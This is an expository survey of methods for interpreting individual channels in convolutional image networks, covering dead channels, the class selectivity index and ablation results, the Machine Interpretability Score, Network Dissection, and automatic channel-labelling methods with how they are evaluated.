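Engineers who prune networks (remove parts to make them smaller) have used the fraction of zeros as a sign of redundancy. *Network Trimming* (2016) calls this fraction the average percentage of zeros and found that it was above 90% for 631 neurons in the 16-layer VGG network, or about 5% of the network's roughly 12,400 channels and fully connected units. The argument for removing these neurons is that a neuron whose output is mostly zero adds little to later layers.

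The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a test in which this criterion helped cut the second convolutional layer of LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, from 50 filters to 24 while maintaining or improving accuracy. But the procedure retrained the network after each round of pruning, so the result shows only that the remaining filters could take over the work. The removed filters may still have been contributing before they were pruned.

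A high fraction of zeros is also normal. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) found that many ReLU layers output more than 70% zeros, and some about 95%. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) reports that the average probability of a positive response generally falls with depth in layers without direct skip connections. A single cutoff on the fraction of zeros for the whole network would therefore pick out mostly deep channels, as well as channels that detect rare things. A channel that responds at ten of 196 positions in one image out of a hundred is zero 99.95% of the time, even if the network needs it to recognise snakes.

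A dead channel is zero at every position of every image. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and remains so. Recovery is difficult because ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so an image on which the channel is zero everywhere contributes no gradient to the channel's weights. A channel that is zero on all images therefore stops learning, although changes in earlier layers could still reactivate it.

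*Can Unstructured Pruning Reduce the Depth in Deep Neural Networks?* (2023) lists three ways for a neuron to be always off: its weights are all zero, its input is always zero, or its weighted sum never rises above zero. An engineer can remove any such neuron without loss. The paper also looks for neurons that are always on. The ReLU leaves their values unchanged, but their output still varies with the image, so they aren't dead.

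A channel whose maximum activation is zero may be dead, and the evidence is stronger when more images are tested. If a channel stays at zero on 10,000 randomly chosen images, it could still activate on up to about 0.03% of all images (with 95% confidence), or about 360 of the 1.2 million in ImageNet's training set. Running the whole training set shows whether the channel activates on any of those images. Occasionally the analyst can tell from the weights that a channel is dead for every possible image. If the inputs come from a ReLU, and the filter's weights and bias are all zero or negative, the channel's output can never be positive.

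To identify nearly dead channels, the analyst needs a different statistic, the share of images on which the channel is non-zero in at least one position. A very low share could mean that the channel usefully detects something rare or that it is a leftover of training. To help tell these apart, the analyst can check whether the few images that activate the channel have a subject in common and whether ablating the channel changes the network's predictions on them.

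In a ResNet, a channel at a block's output can be active even if the block's last filter contributes nothing, because the output includes the sum from earlier blocks. *AP* (2022) uses "dead" for any ReLU neuron whose output is zero on a given training sample, then averages over samples, so its "dead neuron rate" can be high even when every neuron is active on some samples.

### The class selectivity index

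None of these statistics uses the labels of the images. The most widely studied one that does is the class selectivity index. The analyst averages a channel's activation map over its positions, averages the results over all images of each class, and compares the highest class mean with the mean of the other classes:

$$\text{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{others}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{others}}}$$

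If a channel's highest class mean is 4 and the other classes average 1, its index is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. The index is 0 if all classes have the same mean and 1 if only one class produces any response. Rescaling the channel doesn't change the index, because the scale factor cancels.

Very different channels can have the same selectivity index. In a dataset with ten classes, one channel might have a mean activation of 4 for Labradors and 1 for each of the other nine classes. Another might have a mean of 4 for Labradors, 3 for each of three other breeds and 0 for the other six classes. The nine other classes average 1 in both cases, so both channels score 0.6, although the first responds much more to Labradors than to anything else and the second responds to dogs in general. With more classes, a channel can respond to many of them and still score higher. One that responds equally to 100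 dog breeds out of 1,000 classes and to nothing else has an index of 0.82, even though its response doesn't distinguish between those breeds.

A high index may also come from very few images. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a unit that responds only to ten photographs of cats and so has the maximum index of 1. The dataset has 1,000 test images per class, but only about 11% of the 1,000 test images with the highest activations are cats, because 990 of them are tied at zero.

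Chance also raises the index, because the index uses the highest of many class means. Suppose a channel has no class preference and its response varies from image to image with a standard deviation equal to its mean. With 1,000 classes and 50 images of each, the highest class mean will typically be about 46% above the mean of the rest, which gives an index of 0.19. Shuffling the labels and recalculating the index shows how large this effect is for a real channel.

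For a dead channel, the formula for the class selectivity index gives 0/0. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, assign such a channel an index of 0, the same as a channel that responds strongly and equally to every class. They also note that a channel with a little information about every class has a low index, so a low index does not mean the channel is uninformative.

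### Do selective channels matter more?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a channel's selectivity predicts the damage from ablating it. They used a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set single units or whole activation maps to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in the network's loss (its average error score) on test images.

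Selectivity poorly predicted how much damage ablation caused. In the digit network, its rank correlation with the damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had minimal impact. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, ablating selective channels did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

Depth could explain part of the negative correlation, because selectivity rises with depth while ablations do more damage in early layers. Morcos and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation within each layer. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. The result also held when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, a measure that counts information about several classes.

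Selectivity also depends on training choices. CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation had far fewer highly selective channels than those without it, but carried more mutual information per channel. A difference in average selectivity between two networks may therefore reflect only differences in training.

Averaging the drop in accuracy from ablating a channel over all classes can hide a large effect on one of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ablated channels in AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. One channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A fall of 23 points in one class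 out of 365 changes the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the channels in that layer, ablating that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that removing more selective channels does less damage to overall accuracy, but found the reverse for the worst-hit class. How well selectivity predicts this damage is less clear. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22, with some highly selective units critical for individual classes and many others unimportant.

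Single ablations can also underestimate a channel's role, because if two channels carry the same signal, removing either one changes little. Removing many channels in sequence partly avoids this problem. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) did this for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, removing channels either in order of selectivity or at random. Removing random channels did more damage in the first three of the network's four stages, but removing the most selective channels did more in the last. This makes sense, because the last stage has to supply information about classes to the output.

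Recent tests on other kinds of network have also had mixed results. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that turning off class-specific neurons in an audio model affected classification more than turning off random ones. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Restoring the neurons that responded selectively to speckle, or grainy image noise, did not improve the model's reconstructions.

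### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a channel it was built around. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective channels in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\cdot\overline{\text{SI}}$$

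The last term is the average index, taken first within each convolutional layer and then across layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. It leaves out the output layer, which has to be selective. The term penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting of α.

| Network and dataset | Change in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
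|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | falls by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | divided by 5 | falls by 0.5 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | falls by about 1 point |

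Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest setting tested. At a strong setting (α = 5), ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. In ResNet20 the reward also produced many dead channels, which might have explained the lower accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos replaced ReLU with a version that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. This eliminated the dead channels, but accuracy remained poor.

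The penalty doesn't apply to combinations of channels, so the networks' selectivity might have moved there. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew in all but the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed, so in the other layers the selectivity had not simply moved. In another experiment, penalising only the last three layers of ResNet20 lowered its accuracy, while penalising only the first three had little or no effect.

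Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity in ResNet-50 rises sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then falls over the next few in all but the last stage. Penalising selectivity from the start made the network significantly worse, but starting the penalty at epoch 5 made little difference. They suggest that selective channels in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly left over from early training.

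These experiments show that convolutional networks can classify well with little selectivity in individual channels. But a network trained under a penalty may solve the task differently from an ordinary one, so the selective channels of an ordinary network may still matter, as the bed channel did.

Ranking a layer's channels by selectivity therefore shows which channels' responses match the dataset's labels. The ranking is useful for choosing which channels to examine and which classes to test them on. There is some evidence that it also reflects importance in the last stage of ResNet-50 and for damage to individual classes, but it can be misleading about importance to overall accuracy. Measuring importance requires ablating the channels and recording accuracy for each class.

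We don't know whether scale changes this picture in convolutional networks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers, including vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. Neurons with close counterparts in independently trained models became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. If wide convolutional layers divide in the same way, their average selectivity would describe neither group well.

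### What averaging over positions hides

The selectivity index is calculated from each channel's average over an image, so it partly measures how much of the picture the subject fills. For example, a channel might take the value 5 wherever there is a snout, regardless of the animal, and 0 elsewhere. If photographers usually take one breed in close-up, with the snout covering 40 of 196 positions, and another from further away, with the snout covering 10, the channel's means for the two breeds will be 1.02 and 0.26. With only these two classes, the index is 0.6, entirely because of the framing. Using the maximum over positions would give both breeds a mean of 5 and an index of 0, but a maximum is more sensitive to a single stray response.

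Averages also hide channels that respond to a position in the image instead of a pattern. A channel might be active along the border of every image, perhaps because of the padding there, yet have an ordinary mean, variance and fraction of zeros. With one more running total, the analyst can split the variance over all positions into the variance between image averages and the average variance within images. Nearly all of this channel's variance lies within images, but the same could be true of a detector of small, common objects. Averaging the activation maps of many images position by position distinguishes the two, since the border channel will produce a bright frame and the object detector a much more even picture.

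### ChannelExplorer

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents an interactive tool built around per-channel summaries. The tool reduces each activation map to one number, which can be the average absolute value, the maximum, the square root of the sum of squares, or a thresholded sum. The default is the thresholded sum, which adds up the absolute values above a cutoff. Otsu's method chooses the cutoff by dividing the values into a low and a high group. The thresholded sum ignores weak background activity but counts how much of the image responds strongly.

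The tool calculates the summaries before the ReLU or other non-linearity. Taking absolute values at that point can mislead, because −8 counts as much as 8 even though a ReLU would turn −8 into zero.

The main view of individual channels is a heatmap with one row per channel and one column per image, with the columns grouped by class. A channel that responds to only one class appears as a dark stripe across that class's columns. By default, the tool sorts the rows by how far apart the classes are in each channel's summaries. For each pair of classes, it computes the Euclidean distance between the channel's two lists of summaries, then adds up the distances over all pairs.

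This score can rank an erratic channel above one that separates two classes consistently. If a channel outputs 8 for all five images of one class and 0 for all five of another, the distance is 17.9. If another channel outputs 10, 0, 10, 0, 10 for the first class and 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 for the second, the distance is 22.4, although its response hardly depends on the class. The score also increases when a filter's weights are scaled up, so a channel may rank high only because its weights are large.

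The case studies still revealed useful facts, mostly about the data. In InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1, 50 ImageNet images labelled "tiger cat" formed two clusters in the last few layers, one of which contained mislabelled tigers. The class "ox" divided into musk oxen and bulls, and "bison" into animals in cold and hot surroundings. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues then retrained the last layer with 1,002 classes instead of 1,000, and accuracy stayed the same.

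In another case study, the channels at the bottom of the heatmap responded sporadically to all the classes shown. One always responded in the bottom left corner and another along the border, whatever the image, a pattern that a single number per image conceals. Removing the bottom 74% of channels did not affect mean average precision on ImageNet's evaluation images and made the network 12.1% faster on an ordinary processor. This is little evidence that the ranking is good unless removing the same share at random does more harm. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating random sets of channels in AlexNet made a negligible difference, at least for small sets.

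In the user evaluation, nine graduate students who had taken a deep learning course each spent an hour with the tool, with one of its developers as facilitator. They worked with 25 images from five classes. All nine agreed that the two shark classes were the most easily confused with each other, but their answers varied widely on which layers were misleading. After the facilitator explained how channels contribute, they all chose channels from the bottom half of the heatmap as misleading, and removing these channels did not change the model's performance. This shows that people can learn to follow the tool's ordering, but it doesn't show that they find faulty channels better with the tool than without it.

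Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that the tool narrows the search to a region of the network but can't pinpoint a faulty layer or channel. The views become less effective beyond about 100 images per class. A channel that contributes little to the selected classes may still be useful for others, and an analyst should expect this often when viewing only five of ImageNet's thousand classes.

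## Can every channel be scored and labelled automatically?

Automatic scoring methods use the images that activate a channel to estimate how easily a person could learn what it responds to. Automatic labelling methods attach a word or phrase to the channel, such as "dog snout". Activation statistics provide neither this kind of score nor a label. An easily understood channel can still lack a good label if the method's vocabulary doesn't include the right word, and a plausible label can be wrong.

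### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated a test in which people study example images and then pick which of two photographs activates a channel more. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) replaces the people with a measure of visual similarity.

1. Run ImageNet's training images through the network and average the channel's activation map over positions, which gives one number per image.
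2. Take the 200 images with the highest averages and the 200 with the lowest. At each end, use the 180 most extreme as explanations and the other 20 as queries.
3. Build 20 tasks. Each has nine strongly activating explanations (E⁺), nine weakly activating ones (E⁻), and one query from each end (q⁺ and q⁻).
4. Measure the similarity of each query to each explanation and average it over the nine images of each set, which gives *s*(*q*, *E*).
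5. Convert the similarities into a probability of choosing correctly, and average this probability over the 20 tasks.

The similarity measure is DreamSim. It passes both images through several vision networks, each of which turns an image into a list of numbers, and calculates the cosine similarity of the results. Its developers adjusted those networks to match human judgements of which images look alike. The probability in step 5 is

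$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how much more q⁺ leans towards the strongly activating images than q⁻ does. If they lean equally, *p* is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The constant α sets how quickly the probability approaches 1. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to 5% of the channels with human scores and report a value of 0.16. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the bracket can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 can't give a probability above 0.66. Since they report scores of 0.99, the code presumably divides by 0.16 instead.

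On that reading, suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating images and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has 0.32 and 0.37. The bracket is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.56, and the sigmoid of that is 0.83.

The method takes little compute because it runs DreamSim on each image only once and reuses the result for every channel. Scoring a whole network took less than an hour on average on one GPU.

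### Does the score agree with people?

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human scores from the earlier study of nine networks. The correlation was 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for averages over each network. The human scores contain chance variation, which limits the achievable per-unit correlation to about 0.82, according to a simulation.

The per-unit correlation is more informative than the one for network averages, because errors on individual units largely cancel in an average. With an older similarity measure called LPIPS, the per-unit correlation dropped to about 0.5, but the correlation for network averages remained 0.98. A method can therefore rank networks almost perfectly and still be poor at sorting the channels of one layer.

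They also used the MIS to predict which units people would find easy or hard. In InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest among those that nobody had tested. The average MIS was 0.99 for the high-scoring units in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low-scoring ones. They then ran the human test with 236 participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units from the earlier study. This is strong evidence that the MIS predicts performance on this test, at least for separating the highest-scoring units from the lowest.

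### Scores for 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that using human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 at the top. Much of the difference between networks came from the hardest units. In the networks with the most variable scores, the distribution had two peaks, one slightly above 0.5, which suggests a group of units that the example images hardly explain.

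The analysis left out units that gave practically the same output for every training image, since they have no behaviour to explain. Of the 835 networks, 256 had no such units, but in 22 networks they made up more than 5% of all units. The average for a network with many of these units therefore describes only the remaining ones.

More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5 between average MIS and ImageNet accuracy. The networks also differ in architecture and training data, so this comparison can't show that accuracy itself makes units harder to understand. However, the same pattern appeared within a single ResNet-50 over 100 epochs of training. Its average MIS rose to about 0.93 during the first epoch, then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors of colours and shapes, which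 are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

### Are wider layers easier to understand?

Average MIS also rose with layer width. Zimmermann and colleagues sorted convolutional and linear layers into five bins by relative width and found a correlation of 0.94 between width and average score across the bins. Because the correlation is between five averages, it does not show how closely the scores of individual layers follow width.

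Each bin contains many layers, and averaging removes nearly all of the variation among them. A correlation of 0.94 therefore shows that average scores rise fairly steadily with width, but not that width predicts any given layer's score. An appendix chart of the same data gives a correlation of only 0.26, apparently calculated over individual layers. If so, width accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores between layers (0.26² ≈ 0.07). For batch normalisation layers, the correlations were 0.41 across bins and 0.06 in the appendix.

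Depth may explain some of the trend. Convolutional networks usually have their widest layers near the end. Average MIS dips in the first fifth of the network, then rises with depth until it drops in the last tenth. If deep layers score higher for a reason unrelated to width, wide layers will also score higher. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this possible confounder. Comparing layers of different widths at the same depth would help separate the two effects.

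Relative width also compares a layer with others in its own network, so doubling the width of every layer would leave it unchanged. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a wider network would be more interpretable, although Zimmermann and colleagues take it as a hint that widening layers could improve interpretability. Scores increased at the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile, so a few exceptional channels in wide layers don't explain the trend. The trend is probably real, but it is weak and its cause is unknown.

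### What can a high score mean?

An untrained ResNet-50 already scores above the chance level of 0.5. Its units depend heavily on colour. A filter with random weights may happen to give high values for blue and low values for orange. Its top images are then full of sky and sea, and DreamSim can easily match another blue photograph to them. This makes the channel easy to predict even though the network has learned nothing. The analyst should therefore compare a trained layer's scores with those of the same layer before training, as well as with 0.5.

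The main score also tests only extreme responses. The queries come from the top and bottom 200 of about 1.2 million images. In a harder version with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, every network's average score was below about 0.8. A high MIS, like a high score on the human test, is therefore weak evidence of how interpretable a channel's moderate responses are.

A low score can have several causes. Suppose two images of the same subject have a similarity of 0.6 and any other pair has a similarity of 0.2. If a channel's nine top images all show cats, a cat query gives a probability of 0.92. If they show three cats, three cars and three clocks, the average similarity to a cat query falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and the probability falls to 0.70. A channel with a single theme that looks different in every photograph, such as "things made of wood", could get the same score. Telling these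 cases apart requires identifying what the channel detects.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) label a channel by comparing where it is active with regions that people have already labelled. They assembled a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts across scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of its images have labels for individual pixels, though scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

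For each channel, the algorithm collects the activations at every position of every image and finds the threshold that only the highest 0.5% exceed. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation and marks the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the channel's mask. The algorithm then compares the mask with the labelled region for every concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

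$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels in both masks}}{\text{pixels in at least one mask}}$$

It adds up the intersection and union pixel counts over the dataset before dividing, using only images that have labels of the same category as the concept. The channel gets the label with the highest IoU, or no label if that IoU is 0.04 or less.

Suppose a channel's mask covers 500 pixels, the labelled dogs cover 1,000 and the two share 300. The union is 500 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 300/1,200 = 0.25. This is a high score for the method, although 40% of the channel's mask lies outside the dogs and 70% of the dog pixels lie outside the mask. Two masks of equal size need to share only about 8% of each mask's pixels to reach the cut-off of 0.04. A channel labelled a "dog detector" may therefore detect dogs very poorly.

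A good detector can still get a low score, because the fixed threshold limits how high its IoU can be. The IoU can't exceed the area of the smaller mask divided by the area of the larger one, since the intersection fits inside the smaller mask and the union contains the larger. If a channel is active on 0.5% of pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/5 = 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. For this channel, the maximum is below the cut-off for concepts that cover more than 12.5% of pixels or less than 0.02%. These limits are approximate, since the share of active pixels may differ in the images that have labels of a given category.

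Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of pixels, which limits its IoU to about 0.055. The limit is lower for more common colours, so a good detector of one could fail to get a label.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing people 15 images for each channel of an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted. They considered only channels for which people had already agreed on a description, which included 194 of the 256 in the fifth convolutional layer. People accepted 71% of the automatic labels in that layer, compared with 91% of descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, these figures were 37% and 82%. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early channels detect, and in one case the algorithm chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

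### Are single channels special?

Network Dissection also let researchers test whether a layer's channels are more meaningful than other directions. Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of units were just as interpretable as individual units. If that is right, labelling channels has no particular advantage over labelling random combinations of them.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, which replaces them with 256 new, mutually perpendicular directions. With only two channels, *a* for cats and *b* for cars, a 45-degree rotation would produce (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2. The first responds to both cats and cars, and the second responds positively to cars and negatively to cats. The rotation loses no information, because rotating back recovers *a* and *b* exactly.

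They then ran Network Dissection on the new directions and counted the different concepts that matched at least one of them. The number was 80% lower than for the original channels, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The journal version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the count fell in both.

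The rotated layer was about as useful for classification as the original. Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of AlexNet on either the original or the rotated output, and accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original and to 51.7% with the rotated version. Interpretability in this sense is separate from the information a layer contains.

The experiment is good evidence that AlexNet's channels match human concepts better than random directions do. It may also help explain why earlier reports found no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, a mixed direction's top images looked consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single channel's. People who judged only the top images could have missed this.

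But a random direction is a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 channels, it mixes nearly all of them, so it would usually be hard to interpret even if the best directions combined just two or three channels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that single channels are the best directions available, and its result is compatible with the superposition hypothesis. The 80% figure also depends on the cut-off. If a rotation reduced a concept's best IoU from 0.05 to 0.035, the concept would no longer be counted, even though much of the match remained.

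Zhou and colleagues used the same count to study width by changing it directly. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the fifth convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels. After training on scenes, the wider network was about as accurate as the standard one, but the layer matched many more concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 channels did not significantly increase the number of matched concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that separating more would not help it classify scenes. Broden's limited vocabulary could also contribute, since detectors for concepts outside it would not be counted.

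This result is compatible with the MIS trend but measures something different. A layer can match more concepts simply because it has more channels, even if its typical channel is no clearer. If a layer grew from 768 to 2,048 channels and still matched the same number of concepts, the number of concepts per channel would fall by more than half.

### Labels without labelled pixels

Labelling every pixel takes a lot of human work, so later methods use models trained to match images with text. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP to score how well images and texts match. It then compares those scores with the channel's activations and chooses the text that best fits the images that activate the channel strongly.

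Suppose a channel's activations on four photographs are 9, 7, 1 and 0. CLIP's scores for "dog" are 0.30, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.12, and those for "grass" are 0.28, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.10. Both words fit the first photograph, but the correlation with the channel's activations is 0.99 for "dog" and 0.28 for "grass". CLIP-Dissect uses a different measure of fit but makes the same kind of comparison. It needs no labelled images, and the user can add words to the list. However, it can only assign words from the list, and it will repeat any mistakes CLIP makes.

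MILAN (2022) generates its own descriptions, so it doesn't need the fixed list. Hernandez and colleagues collected human descriptions and trained a small captioning network on them to describe the images that activate a channel most strongly. However, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) note in *LINE* that such methods often produce descriptions that are too specific and miss broad concepts. For example, a method might describe the top images as "brown dogs on grass" when the channel responds to dogs in general.

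Describe-and-Dissect, published in 2025, combines existing models. One model captions the highly activating parts of images, a language model summarises the captions into candidate labels, and an image generator makes pictures from those labels. MAIA gives a language model tools to look at the images that activate a channel most, edit them and generate new ones.

In each round of LINE, a language model receives a list of concepts with the activation that each produced and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the channel's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the best three concepts, and the highest-scoring concept overall becomes the label. In one example, the label moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the summary step then produced "physical exercise".

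### Which tests can detect a wrong label?

A label can be too broad or too narrow, and many common tests detect only one of these errors. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a unit that responds to pets. In a dataset of six images, the unit is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that are active | IoU |
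|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When people judge whether a label fits a channel's top images, they estimate only the first of these shares, so the broader label "animal" does as well as "pet". The human check of Network Dissection had this weakness. Tests that generate pictures of the label and measure the channel's response have the opposite weakness. Pictures of dogs activate the channel well, so the narrower label "dog" appears as good as "pet".

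Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks and applied them to 18 measures of label quality, on both vision and language models. In the first check, they took the correct label for a unit and removed half of the inputs it applied to, which made it too narrow. In the second, they doubled the number of inputs the correct label applied to by adding random ones, which made it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score, and the area under the precision–recall curve.

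Many measures barely separate good labels from worse ones because most concepts are rare. Suppose a channel is active only on the 100 images of pets in a set of 10,000, 50 of dogs and 50 of cats. AUC, a popular measure, is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the channel more than a random image without it, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for "pet" and 0.997 for "dog", because only 50 of the 9,950 images without dogs activate the channel. Correlation drops from 1 to 0.71, making "pet" clearly the better label.

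A reliable measure must pass the checks, but passing them doesn't prove that a measure is reliable. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also applied the measures to units whose function they knew, such as outputs that stand for a class. They tested whether each measure scored the correct label higher than incorrect ones, and correlation did best overall.

### How accurate are current labels?

*LINE* reports some of the highest scores for automatic labels so far. On the final averaged channels of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, its labels had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect. LINE also led on ResNet-18 and two vision transformers, though a software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's results on the transformers.

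However, this AUC compares activations on generated images of the label with activations on other images. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this measure favours labels that are too narrow. LINE also selects the concept whose generated images activate the channel most, so its method closely resembles the test.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also report the correlation between a channel's activation on each image and how well the image matches the channel's label, as scored by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. On the same ResNet-50, the correlation was only 0.081 for LINE, 0.066 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect. On both ResNets trained on scenes, Describe-and-Dissect had a higher correlation than LINE, despite its lower AUC. The labels evidently describe images that activate the channels, but they predict little of the variation in activation across images.

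*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also tests labels with generated images, but rescales the result. The label in the vocabulary that produces the lowest average activation gets 0, and the one that produces the highest gets 1. If pictures of beaks, feathers and wheels produce averages of 6, 5 and 1, "feathers" scores (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8. A score of 1 means only that no other label in the vocabulary did better, so "feathers" would score 1 if "beak" were missing.

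The most direct human evidence comes from *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025), which estimates the correlation between labels and activations over the whole ImageNet validation set instead of only the top images. Asking people about every image would have cost about $600 per label. A small random sample wouldn't work either, because a concept that appears in one image in 1,000 would be missing from about 91% of samples of 90 images.

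They therefore used SigLIP's scores and the channel's activations to choose images likely to affect the correlation most, showed people mostly those, and weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. Crowdworkers made errors on about 13% of images, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images showed the concept, that error rate would produce around 6,500 false positives. To reduce these errors, they combined two people's answers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be present. These steps reduced the cost to 72 cents per label.

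The study covered 100 units in the last stage of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer. With a prior that ignored SigLIP, the average correlations were as follows.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.13 | 0.08 |
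| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 |

INVERT chooses a unit's label from the dataset's classes by AUC. Linear Explanations can describe a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but this comparison limited it to one concept. MILAN and Network Dissection didn't reach the human test because they did worse in an automatic preselection. Their correlations on ResNet-50 were 0.09 and 0.12, compared with 0.24 for Linear Explanations.

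Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that Linear Explanations performed best, probably because it fits the whole range of activations instead of only the highest. That explanation is plausible, but the size of the lead is less certain. On ResNet-50, Linear Explanations led Describe-and-Dissect by about 0.02, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013. The lead was larger when SigLIP supplied the prior, but this version of Linear Explanations also learns from SigLIP, so the comparison may favour it. Oikarinen and Weng also developed Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. *LINE* didn't include Linear Explanations in its main comparison, so it doesn't show which of the two is better.

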